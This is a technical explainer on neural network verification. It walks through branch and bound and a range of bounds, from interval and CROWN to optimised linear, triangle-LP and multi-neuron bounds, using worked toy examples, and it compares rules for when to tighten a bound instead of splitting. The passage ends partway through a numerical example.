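# Escalating from cheap to tight bounds in neural network verification

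## How splitting and bounding verify a neural network

Neural network verification means proving that a neural network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given region. Testing can find a violation but can't prove that none exists. A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole region and tries to return either a proof or an input that breaks the property. Verifiers are used on image classifiers, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and neural controllers, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared them on common benchmarks since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best performers in the latest round again combine fast bounds computed on graphics processors (GPUs) with branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into subproblems until a bound settles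 each one.

### The query

A feed-forward network alternates linear layers, which take weighted sums, with simple nonlinear functions, usually the ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A verification query combines the network with an input region and a property of the outputs. In the standard example, adversarial robustness, the region contains every image made by changing each pixel of a correctly classified image by at most ε. The property is that the correct label still scores higher than every other label, so no change of that size can alter the classification.

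Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put such queries into one form. The correct label's score minus a rival's score is a margin, and one extra linear layer can compute it. Where several margins must all be positive, further layers can take the smallest. The result is a network with a single output f(x), and the query becomes:

min f(x) > 0, over all x in the input region.

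If the minimum is positive, the property holds with a margin equal to that minimum. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

If f were linear, linear programming would find its minimum quickly. ReLUs make the problem NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A ReLU is still linear if its input stays positive over the whole region, where it returns the input unchanged, or stays negative, where it returns zero. The difficulty comes only from unstable neurons, whose inputs can take either sign, and k of them allow up to 2^k combinations of phases.

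A toy network from Bunel and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −2 to 2. Its two hidden neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂), and the output y is minus the sum of their ReLUs. The property to verify is y > −5, so the margin is f = y + 5. Since y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, its minimum is −4, so the smallest margin is 1 and the property is true.

### Lower bounds and what they prove

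On a real network, nobody can read off the minimum like that. A verifier instead builds a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and usually some things it cannot. Minimising over this larger set gives a lower bound, a value that the margin cannot fall below. A positive lower bound therefore proves that the margin is positive, but a negative one is inconclusive because the low value may come from behaviour that only the relaxation allows. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a negative bound that arises this way a false alarm.

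The relaxation that needs the least computation gives each neuron its own numerical range and ignores how neurons depend on each other. In the toy network, each hidden neuron has an input between −4 and 4, so its output is between 0 and 4. These ranges give y ≥ −8 and a margin of at least −3, which is inconclusive. The calculation allows both neurons to output 4 at once, although their inputs always have opposite signs.

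A linear bound keeps that dependence. The line (z + 4)/2 lies on or above the ReLU for z from −4 to 4. With s = x₁ + x₂, the two outputs therefore sum to at most (s + 4)/2 + (−s + 4)/2 = 4. So y ≥ −4 and the margin is at least 1, which proves the query.

A verifier is sound if its "verified" answers are always correct, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite yes or no. A single relaxation is sound but incomplete. An adversarial attack, which follows gradients in search of a violation, has the opposite limitation because it can refute a property but never prove one.

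Completeness does not limit how long a verifier takes to answer. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that went on to win, on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them timed out. Soundness is also limited in practice, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round. The competition's organisers now count a counterexample against another tool's proof only if it meets the specification with zero tolerance in a fixed reference run of the network.

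### Branch and bound, step by step

Branch and bound turns an incomplete bounding method into a complete verifier. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including the logic-based solvers Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of it. The search keeps a list of open subproblems, initially only the original query, and repeats the following steps.

1. Take a subproblem from the list, commonly the one with the lowest bound so far. GPU verifiers take hundreds or thousands together.
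2. Compute a lower bound on the margin there. If it is positive, close the subproblem.
3. If not, run the network on some input from the subproblem, often one that the bound computation itself produced. A negative margin is a counterexample and ends the search.
4. If neither happens, split the subproblem in two and put both halves on the list.

If the list of open subproblems is empty, the property holds everywhere. Until then, the lowest bound among them is a valid bound for the whole query, and it gradually rises as the search continues.

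Splitting works because a smaller subproblem has a tighter relaxation. One way to split is to halve the range of an input coordinate, which shrinks every neuron's range and fixes some unstable neurons in one phase. This suits networks with few inputs. On ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark with five inputs, Bunel and colleagues solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour by input splitting, while Reluplex solved 79.3% after two hours. The same method did badly on images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

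The alternative is to split on a ReLU phase. One half assumes that an unstable neuron's input is negative and the other that it is positive, so the neuron is linear in each half. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes this as far more efficient for high-dimensional inputs. The splitting also ends eventually, because there are only finitely many unstable neurons.

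Even after every neuron has been split, a bound can still be loose if it ignores the split conditions. In the toy network, suppose the search uses interval bounds and assumes that both hidden neurons have non-negative inputs. Only inputs with x₁ + x₂ = 0 satisfy both assumptions, and there y is 0. But an interval bound that ignores the split conditions still lets each neuron output up to 4 and still returns −3, with no neuron left to split. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the common linear bounds have a similar problem. They can fail to detect that phase assumptions contradict each other, which makes the search incomplete. The paper also proved that the search is complete again if a linear program that includes the split conditions detects every infeasible subproblem with no neurons left to split.

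The order in which the search visits subproblems matters mostly when the property is false. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) prioritizes subproblems that seem more likely to contain a counterexample, since finding one ends the run. If the property is true, the search must close every branch regardless of order.

### Only the sign counts

A verifier can close a subproblem as soon as it finds a lower bound above zero, so a bound of 0.01 works as well as a bound of 5. If the toy query asked only for y > −9, the interval bound would give a margin of at least 1 and the linear bound a margin of at least 5. Either would be enough, so any extra time spent computing the linear bound would be wasted.

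Raising a bound from −3 to −0.1 leaves the subproblem open because the bound is still below zero, so the verifier has to split. The tightening may help after the split, because a child's bound is at least as tight as its parent's when the verifier uses the same method for both, and children that start near zero may need few further splits. How much of the gain carries over to the children varies.

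### Running time as a product

Total running time is roughly

T = N × c,

where N is the number of subproblems the search visits and c is the average cost of handling one. A tighter bound lowers N, because it closes subproblems nearer the root and so removes all the descendants they would have had. The saving can be large: *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree of exponentially increasing size, which verifiers restrain by tightening bounds after each split. The same tighter bound raises c. It pays for itself only if N falls by a larger factor than c rises, that is, by more than the overhead ratio, the tighter bound's running time divided by the cheaper one's.

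On the toy network, interval bounds with input splitting give −3 at the root, −1 on each half of x₁'s range, and 1 on each of the four quarters after also halving x₂'s range. This takes seven interval bounds, compared with one linear bound, so the linear bound is faster here if it takes less than seven times as long to compute as an interval bound.

On real networks, tighter bounds sometimes save time overall and sometimes don't. On a 20-property subset of ACAS Xu, Bunel and colleagues timed Planet at 0.0015 seconds per subproblem. Their own variant, reluBaB, splits on ReLUs and recomputes every neuron's range by linear programming after each split. It took 1.69 seconds per subproblem, over a thousand times as long, though the ratio is not purely due to the bounds because the two programs also differ in language and linear-programming solver. reluBaB still clearly outperformed Planet on the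 full benchmark because it needed far fewer subproblems. On a convolutional image classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, however, reluBaB solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds. Its bounds were still tight, but each subproblem took too long.

Xu and colleagues instead made bounds faster to compute. On their easiest set of image queries, a verifier that solves a linear program for each subproblem averaged 585 branches and 522.5 seconds. Their verifier, which uses optimised linear bounds on a GPU and the same basic rule for choosing splits, averaged 2,589 branches and 11.9 seconds. The number of branches, N, rose by a factor of 4.4, while the time per branch, c, fell by a factor of about 195. A good part of that fall is due to the hardware and to bounding hundreds of subproblems at once, which ordinary linear-programming solvers cannot easily do.

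So neither factor can be judged alone, and a verifier does not have to choose one bound for everything. Suppose it tries the cheap bound on every subproblem and runs the tight one only on the fraction p that stays undecided. The average cost is then

c = c_cheap + p × c_tight.

If the tight bound settles every subproblem that the cheap bound does, trying the cheap bound first results in the same number of subproblems, N, as using the tight bound throughout. If the tight bound takes ten times as long to compute, the two-stage method is faster whenever the cheap bound settles more than a tenth of the subproblems, which is an easy condition to meet. It is harder to choose between computing the tight bound for the undecided subproblems and splitting them again without it.

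### Where a verifier can escalate

Escalation, the switch to a tighter and costlier bound, can happen at the level of the whole query, one subproblem or one neuron.

Verifiers usually handle a whole query in the order that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes for control problems. They run an adversarial attack, then a single bounding pass over the full region, then branch and bound if both fail. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, runs an attack, a one-pass linear bound and an optimised linear bound but never splits, so its results indicate how far the early stages get. Ladner and colleagues credit it with solving 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Most of SuperSimple's successes were counterexamples. It proved 544 properties where α,β-CROWN proved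 1,982, so branch and bound still accounts for most proofs of true properties.

A verifier can also decide whether to escalate separately for each subproblem, instead of following a fixed sequence for the whole query. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) uses a simple adaptive rule to decide whether a subproblem is "easy", in which case a loose bound is enough, or needs a tighter one.

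Most relaxations also need a range for the input of every unstable neuron, and finding each range means solving two smaller bounding problems, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that this can mean thousands of computations per subproblem for medium-sized convolutional networks. Verifiers therefore tend to use fast bounds for inner neurons and keep the slower one for the final output. De Palma and colleagues go further and compute the inner ranges only once, at the root. This loosens the bounds, but the search visits more subproblems in the same time and finishes sooner.

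A verifier can also tighten the bounds on only some neurons. BaBSRL, a variant that Bunel and colleagues tested, uses linear programming for the layer just before the split neuron and quickly computed bounds for the remaining layers. On small synthetic networks with strongly correlated neurons, it beat the versions that tightened every layer or none, though a general-purpose integer-programming solver beat all three.

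## The available bounds, from cheapest to tightest

One small network is enough to show how the bounds differ. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and its margin is

f = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.2).

A larger constant c makes it easier to prove that f is positive. The three ReLUs, in the order of the formula, have inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃ and outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, and z₃ ranges from −1.2 to 0.8, so all three neurons are unstable. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the margin is c − 2 − 0 + 0.8 = c − 1.2, and the tightest bound below proves that no input gives a smaller one. The property therefore holds whenever c is above 1.2, but most of the bounds need a larger c to prove it.

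### Interval bounds

An interval bound consists of the lower and upper ends of each neuron's range, computed layer by layer from the input. For a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the lower end uses the low end of each xᵢ with a positive weight and the high end of each xᵢ with a negative weight. The upper end does the reverse. A ReLU then turns a range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The computation takes about as long as running the network twice.

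In the example, y₁ and y₂ can each be as high as 2 and y₃ as low as 0, so f is at least c − 4. This bound is 2.8 below the true minimum for two reasons. First, it uses 2 for both y₁ and y₂, but y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Second, it uses 0 for y₃, but y₁ or y₂ can reach 2 only when x₁ = 1, and y₃ is then 0.8.

### One-pass linear bounds

A linear bound encloses every unstable ReLU between two lines. For an input range with l < 0 < u, these are

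αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced the best-known version, CROWN, which also handles activation functions other than the ReLU.

CROWN works backwards from the output. It starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs and replaces each output with one of its two lines. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) gives the rule for choosing: the lower line if the weight is positive, the upper line otherwise. Each choice can only reduce the total, so the result is still a lower bound. CROWN then writes every z in terms of the previous layer's outputs and repeats the replacement until only the network's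 inputs remain. That leaves a linear function a·x + d, which is easy to minimise. If each input can move by at most ε from a centre x⁰, the minimum is

a·x⁰ + d − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

In the example, y₁ and y₂ have negative weights, so CROWN replaces them with (z₁ + 2)/2 and (z₂ + 2)/2. The x₂ terms cancel, and the sum is x₁ + 2. The third ReLU has a positive weight, so it needs a lower line, and the result depends on that line's slope, α. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) gives CROWN's fixed rule as slope 1 if u ≥ −l and slope 0 otherwise. Here u is 0.8 and −l is 1.2, so the slope is 0 and y₃ drops out. This leaves c − x₁ − 2, which has a minimum of c − 3 at x₁ = 1.

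The rule picks the line that encloses the least area with the ReLU. That area is (1 − α)u²/2 + αl²/2, which is smallest at α = 1 when u exceeds −l and at α = 0 when −l exceeds u. However, a small area does not guarantee a good bound on the margin. auto_LiRPA's documentation, *Bound Options*, lists several alternatives, including a slope of 1 everywhere and a slope equal to the upper line's. On the example, the first would give c − 2.2 and the second, with slope 0.4, c − 2.68. Both bounds are better than the default's here, but with other weights they could be worse. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) notes that any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a tightest lower line, since no other valid line lies above it over the whole range.

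The backward pass for the margin takes little compute, but finding the inner ranges by the same method takes two more passes per neuron. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* avoids most of these extra passes by taking the ranges from interval bounds and running the backward pass only for the margin. In the example, both methods give the same ranges because every ReLU input is a weighted sum of the network's inputs. In deeper layers, interval ranges are usually wider, which makes the upper lines looser.

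### Optimised linear bounds

Since every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the best one. With the slope left open, the example's margin satisfies

f ≥ c − x₁ − 2 + α(x₁ − 0.2).

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 1, where it equals c − 3 + 0.8α. Raising α from 0 to 1 lifts the bound from c − 3 to c − 2.2.

On a real network, α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent. It computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to all the slopes, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and clips them to [0, 1]. Each iteration takes a backward bounding pass plus the gradient computation, so twenty iterations take at least twenty times as long as a single pass. auto_LiRPA starts from the slopes of one CROWN pass and by default keeps the best bound it has found. Every intermediate bound is valid, so the verifier can stop before the slopes converge.

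The slopes take up memory too. A neuron's best slope depends on what the verifier is bounding, so the margin and each inner range can have their own set. If every inner range has its own, a network with L layers of d neurons has on the order of L²d² slopes (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Beta-CROWN*). Sharing one set among all the ranges in a layer reduces this to the order of L²d but makes the bound slightly looser. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) found that these slopes, rather than the network's weights, are the memory bottleneck during branch and bound.

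After a split on a ReLU phase, α-CROWN treats the split neuron as linear, but it still minimises over the whole input region, including inputs that put the neuron in the other phase. β-CROWN, from Wang and colleagues, adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for every split. If the subproblem requires the neuron's pre-activation z to satisfy z ≤ 0, adding βz to the margin cannot raise it, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the margin. If the subproblem requires z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz instead. Gradient ascent then adjusts the multipliers along with the slopes.

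Suppose a subproblem of the example assumes z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. Adding the two conditions gives x₁ ≤ 0, so z₃ is at most −0.2 and the third ReLU must be off. Without multipliers, the upper end of z₃'s range would stay at 0.8. With them,

z₃ ≤ (x₁ − 0.2) − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂),

and setting both multipliers to ½ cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves −0.2.

The multipliers also fix the problem Xu and colleagues identified with contradictory splits. If the same subproblem also assumed z₃ ≥ 0, no input would satisfy all three conditions. Setting β₁ = β₂ = β and β₃ = 1 + 2β then gives a lower bound of c + 0.4β, which grows without limit as β increases. This shows that the subproblem is empty, so the verifier can discard it. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these multipliers is complete without a separate linear-programming check.

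### The triangle linear program

A linear bound has to use a single lower line for each ReLU. The triangle relaxation keeps both extreme ones, with slopes 0 and 1, and adds the upper line:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, these three conditions enclose a triangle. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes it as the most precise relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. A solver such as Gurobi minimises the margin over the inputs and all the neurons together, subject to these conditions and the exact equations of the linear layers. This takes far longer than a backward pass because the optimisation problem has variables for every neuron in the network.

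On the example, the solver would return c − 2.2, the same as the optimised linear bound. One point that attains this minimum is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where the relaxation allows y₁ = y₂ = 1.5 although the true value of both is 1.

The two results agree because the bounds are all solutions, of differing quality, to the same problem. Every linear program has a dual, which is a maximisation over multipliers. Each choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, and the best choice gives the program's exact optimum. De Palma and colleagues point out that the interval bound sets all the multipliers in one such dual to zero, while CROWN computes a particular non-zero setting in one backward pass. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with the best possible α and β gives exactly the optimum of the triangle program with the split conditions included. With the same input ranges, interval, one-pass and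 optimised linear bounds can therefore be as tight as the triangle program's bound, but never tighter.

The condition about ranges matters because a narrower range gives a smaller triangle. Verifiers usually keep the ranges fixed while the solver runs. β-CROWN can optimise them together with the margin, and Wang and colleagues report that it then generally gives tighter bounds than the usual linear program. This adds many variables in their larger networks. It also makes the optimisation non-convex, so gradient ascent may miss the best setting, though any bound it reaches is still valid. Optimising the ranges would not help at the root of the example, where they are already exact.

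### Bounds that can beat the triangle

The triangle is the tightest relaxation of a ReLU if all that is known is the range of its input. But z₁ is also known to be the sum of x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, use that information to derive the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. For the first neuron this gives two conditions,

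y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1,

and the triangle's upper line is only their average. The second neuron similarly satisfies y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding this to y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, so f is at least c − 2. The gain over the triangle is 0.2, though the method still relaxes each ReLU separately.

A multi-neuron constraint limits several outputs together. The useful one here is

y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

It holds for every input. If both ReLUs are on, the left side is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₁ is at most 1. If only one is on, the left side is at most x₁ + |x₂|, and if neither is, it is 0. Combined with y₃ ≥ x₁ − 0.2, the constraint gives

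f ≥ c − (x₁ + 1) + (x₁ − 0.2) = c − 1.2,

which is the true minimum.

The two triangles allowed y₁ + y₂ to reach x₁ + 2, so the joint constraint lowers the limit by 1. For any ReLU, y − z/2 equals |z|/2, so the two triangles and the joint constraint are all limits on |z₁| + |z₂|. Taken separately, the ranges of z₁ and z₂ allow every pair (z₁, z₂) in a square, where |z₁| + |z₂| can reach 4. The inputs can only produce pairs in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which has half the square's area. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of enlargement, from the diamond to the square, geometric loss, and shows that α-CROWN's lines are as tight as possible for a box, so its looseness comes from using a box.

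Finding joint constraints takes extra computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* fixes the coefficients in advance and looks for the smallest valid constant. In the example, the method bounds the expression (y₁ − z₁/2) + (y₂ − z₂/2) for each combination of phases and keeps the largest bound. The expression equals x₁ with both ReLUs on, x₂ or −x₂ with one on, and −x₁ with neither on. None of these can exceed 1, so the constant is 1. This requires a small case split, but the verifier can reuse the constraint in every later subproblem.

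The number of possible constraints grows quickly with the size of the neuron group. If each constraint uses coefficients of −1, 0 or 1 and involves at least two neurons, a group of d neurons has 3^d − 2d − 1 possible constraints, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The paper therefore generates constraints for only a few selected neurons. With this method supplying the initial bounds, the verifier Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries, compared with 202 using one-pass bounds alone and 94 when it generated constraints for nearly every neuron.

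Linking several neurons does not always help. The first such method, k-ReLU, handles up to k unstable neurons together, along with their inputs. Mao and colleagues show that it is no better than the triangle when a layer has only one unstable neuron. Their example computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both the triangle and k-ReLU give an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. A constraint that also includes the stable neuron carrying x₂ gives exactly 1.

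Joint constraints can't fully replace splitting. Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest convex relaxation of each layer can give bounds that are wrong by any amount on some networks. In one of their examples, the first layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1), which any convex relaxation of that layer must include. The next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint but at least 1 at every point the first layer can produce. The same limitation holds for relaxations that span any fixed fraction of the network's layers.

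### Which bound is enough

For the example network, c decides which bounds can prove the property without splitting:

| Bound | Lower bound on f | Proves f > 0 when | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | c − 4 | c > 4 | One forward sweep with two numbers per neuron |
| One-pass linear (CROWN's rule) | c − 3 | c > 3 | One backward pass, plus the input ranges |
| Optimised linear | c − 2.2 | c > 2.2 | Repeated backward passes with gradients |
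| Triangle linear program | c − 2.2 | c > 2.2 | A linear program over all neurons |
| Single ReLU with its weighted sum | c − 2 | c > 2 | A larger linear program or a modified backward pass |
| Joint constraint on y₁ and y₂ | c − 1.2 | c > 1.2 | Finding the constraint, then bounding with it |

If c is 5, the bound in the first row is enough, and the later rows are unnecessary. If c is 2.5, the optimised linear bound is enough, and solving the triangle program would take longer to reach the same answer.

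At c = 1.5, a verifier using optimised linear bounds can still finish, but it has to split. The bound at the root is −0.7. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two children. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the bound stays at −0.7, because at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the second ReLU's upper line still allows y₂ = 1 when its true value is 0. Where z₁ ≤ 0, the bound rises to −0.1. The best slope for the third ReLU in this child is 0.5, and reusing the root's best slope of 1 would leave the bound at −0.7.

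Both children remain open, so the verifier splits them on the second ReLU. Three of the four grandchildren have a bound of 0.3 and the fourth, where the first two ReLUs are off, has a bound of 1.5. The proof takes seven subproblems, counting the root, two children and four grandchildren. The joint constraint gives 0.3 at the root, so a proof that uses it needs only one subproblem.

If each optimised linear bound takes the same time, the joint constraint saves time only if finding and using it takes less than seven times as long as computing one such bound. The threshold falls to six if the verifier has already tried the optimised bound at the root, since that time is spent either way. It may fall further on a GPU, which can bound both children at once and then all four grandchildren. The threshold also depends on c, because for c above 1.6 and up to 2.2, the child with z₁ ≤ 0 closes immediately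 and splitting needs five subproblems in total.

Mao and colleagues proved a more general version of this advantage. In the worst case, branch and bound with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more final subproblems than it does with a single-neuron relaxation, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer. However, they counted the subproblems needed to find the exact minimum, and a verifier only needs the minimum's sign. The theorem also assumes an ideal relaxation that would take very long to compute on a large network, so it gives the possible reduction in N but not the increase in c_tight, the time per bound.

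### Measured speed and tightness

De Palma and colleagues compared many of these bounds in an early GPU measurement. They used a convolutional network with 6,244 ReLUs, trained to resist attacks, and bounded its margins on images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Each pixel could change by up to 12/255. For each method, they recorded the time to bound the outputs and the gap to the exact optimum of the triangle program. All methods used the same precomputed ranges, so the timings exclude most of the work on inner neurons.

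Interval bounds were the fastest to compute but consistently very loose. CROWN took about as long as an older one-pass method by Wong and Kolter but gave much tighter bounds on average. Gurobi solved the triangle program exactly but was extremely slow. Stopping it early made the bounds significantly worse and did not noticeably reduce the running time, because each iteration is slow.

Three iterative solvers for duals of the triangle program fell between these extremes. They started from CROWN's result and removed its loosest bounds within a few iterations. Longer runs significantly improved the average bound, but the solvers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. A second test, on a network trained without defence and with pixel changes of up to 5/255, gave a similar ranking, though one of the three solvers still returned rather loose bounds on some properties after 1,040 iterations.

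The experiment did not include α-CROWN, so that factor of a thousand does not measure α-CROWN's overhead ratio. The factor comes from 2021 code on a single Titan V GPU, with Gurobi on four processor cores, and it depends on how many iterations the solvers ran. The ranking is more informative than the ratio because it follows from how much of the triangle program each method solves.

Published timings are less uniform for bounds tighter than the triangle relaxation. Wang and colleagues collected results for several verifiers on the same 1,000 images per dataset, but on different hardware. The table gives the share of images that each verifier proved robust and its average time per image. kPoly and PRIMA use multi-neuron constraints, while OptC2V is the linear-programming verifier of Tjandraatmadja and Anderson. The last column gives the share of images on which attacks failed, which is an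 upper limit on the share any verifier could prove robust.

| Network | CROWN | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8%, 3 s | 34.7%, 477 s | 43.6%, 55 s | 59.8%, 42 s | 73.2% |
| MNIST MLP 8×200 | 25.9%, 5.6 s | 50.6%, 464 s | 52.8%, 3,451 s | 62.4%, 395 s | 91.1% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 71.1%, 21 s | 73.6%, 40 s | 77.1%, 102 s | 77.5%, 11 s | 80.4% |
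| CIFAR ResNet | 24.1%, 1 s | 24.5%, 91 s | could not run | 24.8%, 1.7 s | 24.8% |

On the small convolutional network, PRIMA proved nearly four times as many images as CROWN but took 14 times as long. On the ResNet, CROWN was already within 0.7 percentage points of the limit, so a tighter bound could prove almost no additional images. The "modest increase in computational effort" that Tjandraatmadja and Anderson report for OptC2V is relative to similar algorithms. Compared with a single backward pass, OptC2V took from about 5 times as long on ConvBig to more than 600 times as long on the fully connected network.

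Chiu and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, for input regions that are balls, defined by Euclidean distance instead of a separate limit on each pixel. The corners of a box drawn around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so separate ranges lose much more precision than they do for the usual pixel limits. The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, also uses the fact that each layer's ReLU inputs are a linear image of the previous layer's region, the information that turned the square into a diamond in the example. This would normally require a computationally demanding matrix condition, which the method replaces with a simpler sufficient one that runs on a GPU.

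On an adversarially trained MNIST network, α-CROWN proved none of the images robust in an average of 2.46 seconds, while the new bound proved 90.5% in 4.39 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network the figures were 0.5% in 2.51 seconds and 39.5% in 24.57 seconds. The new bound therefore took about 1.8 times as long as α-CROWN on the first network and about 10 times as long on the second, so a ratio measured on one network is not a reliable guide to another.

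## Rules that weigh a tighter bound against more splitting

When the faster, looser bound leaves a subproblem unresolved, a verifier must choose between tightening the bound and splitting again. Overhead ratios differ widely between networks, and the gain from splitting changes within a single search, so a good escalation rule needs measurements from the current run.

Two published rules work from such measurements, and they can give opposite answers from the same numbers. Both come from a research group at Oxford, whose public verifier *oval bab* grew out of the papers that describe them. Four symbols are enough to state both rules:

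- l is the cheap lower bound on an open subproblem, so it is negative.
- i is the average gain from one split, meaning the amount by which a child's bound exceeds its parent's.
- Δ is the extra tightness, meaning the amount by which the tighter bound exceeds the cheap one on the same subproblem.
- r is the overhead ratio.

### Comparing gains per unit of time

De Palma and colleagues wrote their rule for BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound), a verifier that bounds each subproblem by dual iterations on the triangle relaxation. The same solver computes both the quick bound and the tight one, running more iterations for the tight one. Iterations have diminishing returns, so a simple approach is to plot the root's bound against the number of iterations and fix that number near where the gains level off. But splitting also has diminishing returns. At some depth in the tree, extra iterations become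 a better use of time than extra splits, and fixing the number of iterations ignores this change.

BaDNB therefore has a ladder of settings, each with more iterations than the last, and starts on the lowest. Suppose the current setting takes time t₁ per subproblem and the next takes t₂. A split followed by the current bound gains i in time t₁, while the next setting gains Δ in time t₂. The next setting gains more per unit of time if Δ/t₂ > i/t₁. Since r = t₂/t₁, this is the same as

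i < Δ/r.

When this holds, the verifier moves the whole search up one setting, and the rule has no step for moving it back down. Using one setting for the whole search suits batched bounding on a GPU.

The gain i is an exponential moving average, which gives recent splits more weight than old ones. After each split, the verifier computes

new average = a × latest gain + (1 − a) × parent's average,

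with a fixed weight a between 0 and 1. Each path through the tree has its own average. To decide about a batch, BaDNB uses the average of the subproblem with the lowest bound in it.

The verifier estimates Δ on a single test subproblem, the first one the search reaches at depth 4. De Palma and colleagues chose that depth so that the measurement would reflect the effect of some splits. Queries that finish before depth 4 also skip the test. On the paper's three main benchmark networks, adjusting the iterations this way shortened average running times by 6% to 28%.

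### Comparing the sizes of two trees

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* takes another approach, called stratified bounding. The faster bound again comes from dual iterations on the triangle relaxation, but the tighter one comes from a relaxation that treats each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The rule predicts how many subproblems the search would still have to visit with each bound.

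The prediction starts from a subproblem with bound l and supposes that every split raises both children's bounds by i. After d splits, every bound on that level is l + d × i, which reaches zero when d = −l/i. If all paths have this length, the subtree is a complete binary tree with 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^d subproblems, which add up to

cheap size = 2^(−l/i + 1) − 1.

The tighter bound is higher by Δ at every subproblem, so its tree is

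tight size = 2^(−(l + Δ)/i + 1) − 1.

Each subproblem takes r times as long with the tighter bound. Switching therefore saves time if

cheap size / tight size > r.

This applies the earlier running-time product, N × c, to one subtree. When the condition holds, the verifier marks the subtree as hard and uses the tighter bound on every subproblem in it, without trying the faster bound first. It can keep using the faster bound on other subtrees.

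*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* estimates Δ once, at the root of the search, and tracks i with the same kind of moving average as BaDNB. It takes l from the subproblem's parent, because the verifier has to choose a bound before computing one for the subproblem. This makes both predicted trees one level too deep, but the ratio between them barely changes.

Researchers in integer programming, where branch and bound is the standard method, also use gains in the bound to reason about tree size. *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) gives a theoretical model for choosing splits by how much each one improves the bound. The stratified rule uses the same quantity to choose a bound instead of a split.

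### One subproblem, two decisions

In one example, a subproblem has a lower bound of l = −0.6, each split raises the bound by i = 0.1, and the tighter method raises it by Δ = 0.2. With the looser bound, the search needs six levels of splits to reach zero, so the tree has 2^7 − 1 = 127 subproblems. With the tighter bound, it starts from −0.4 and needs four levels, so the tree has 2^5 − 1 = 31 subproblems, a ratio of 4.1.

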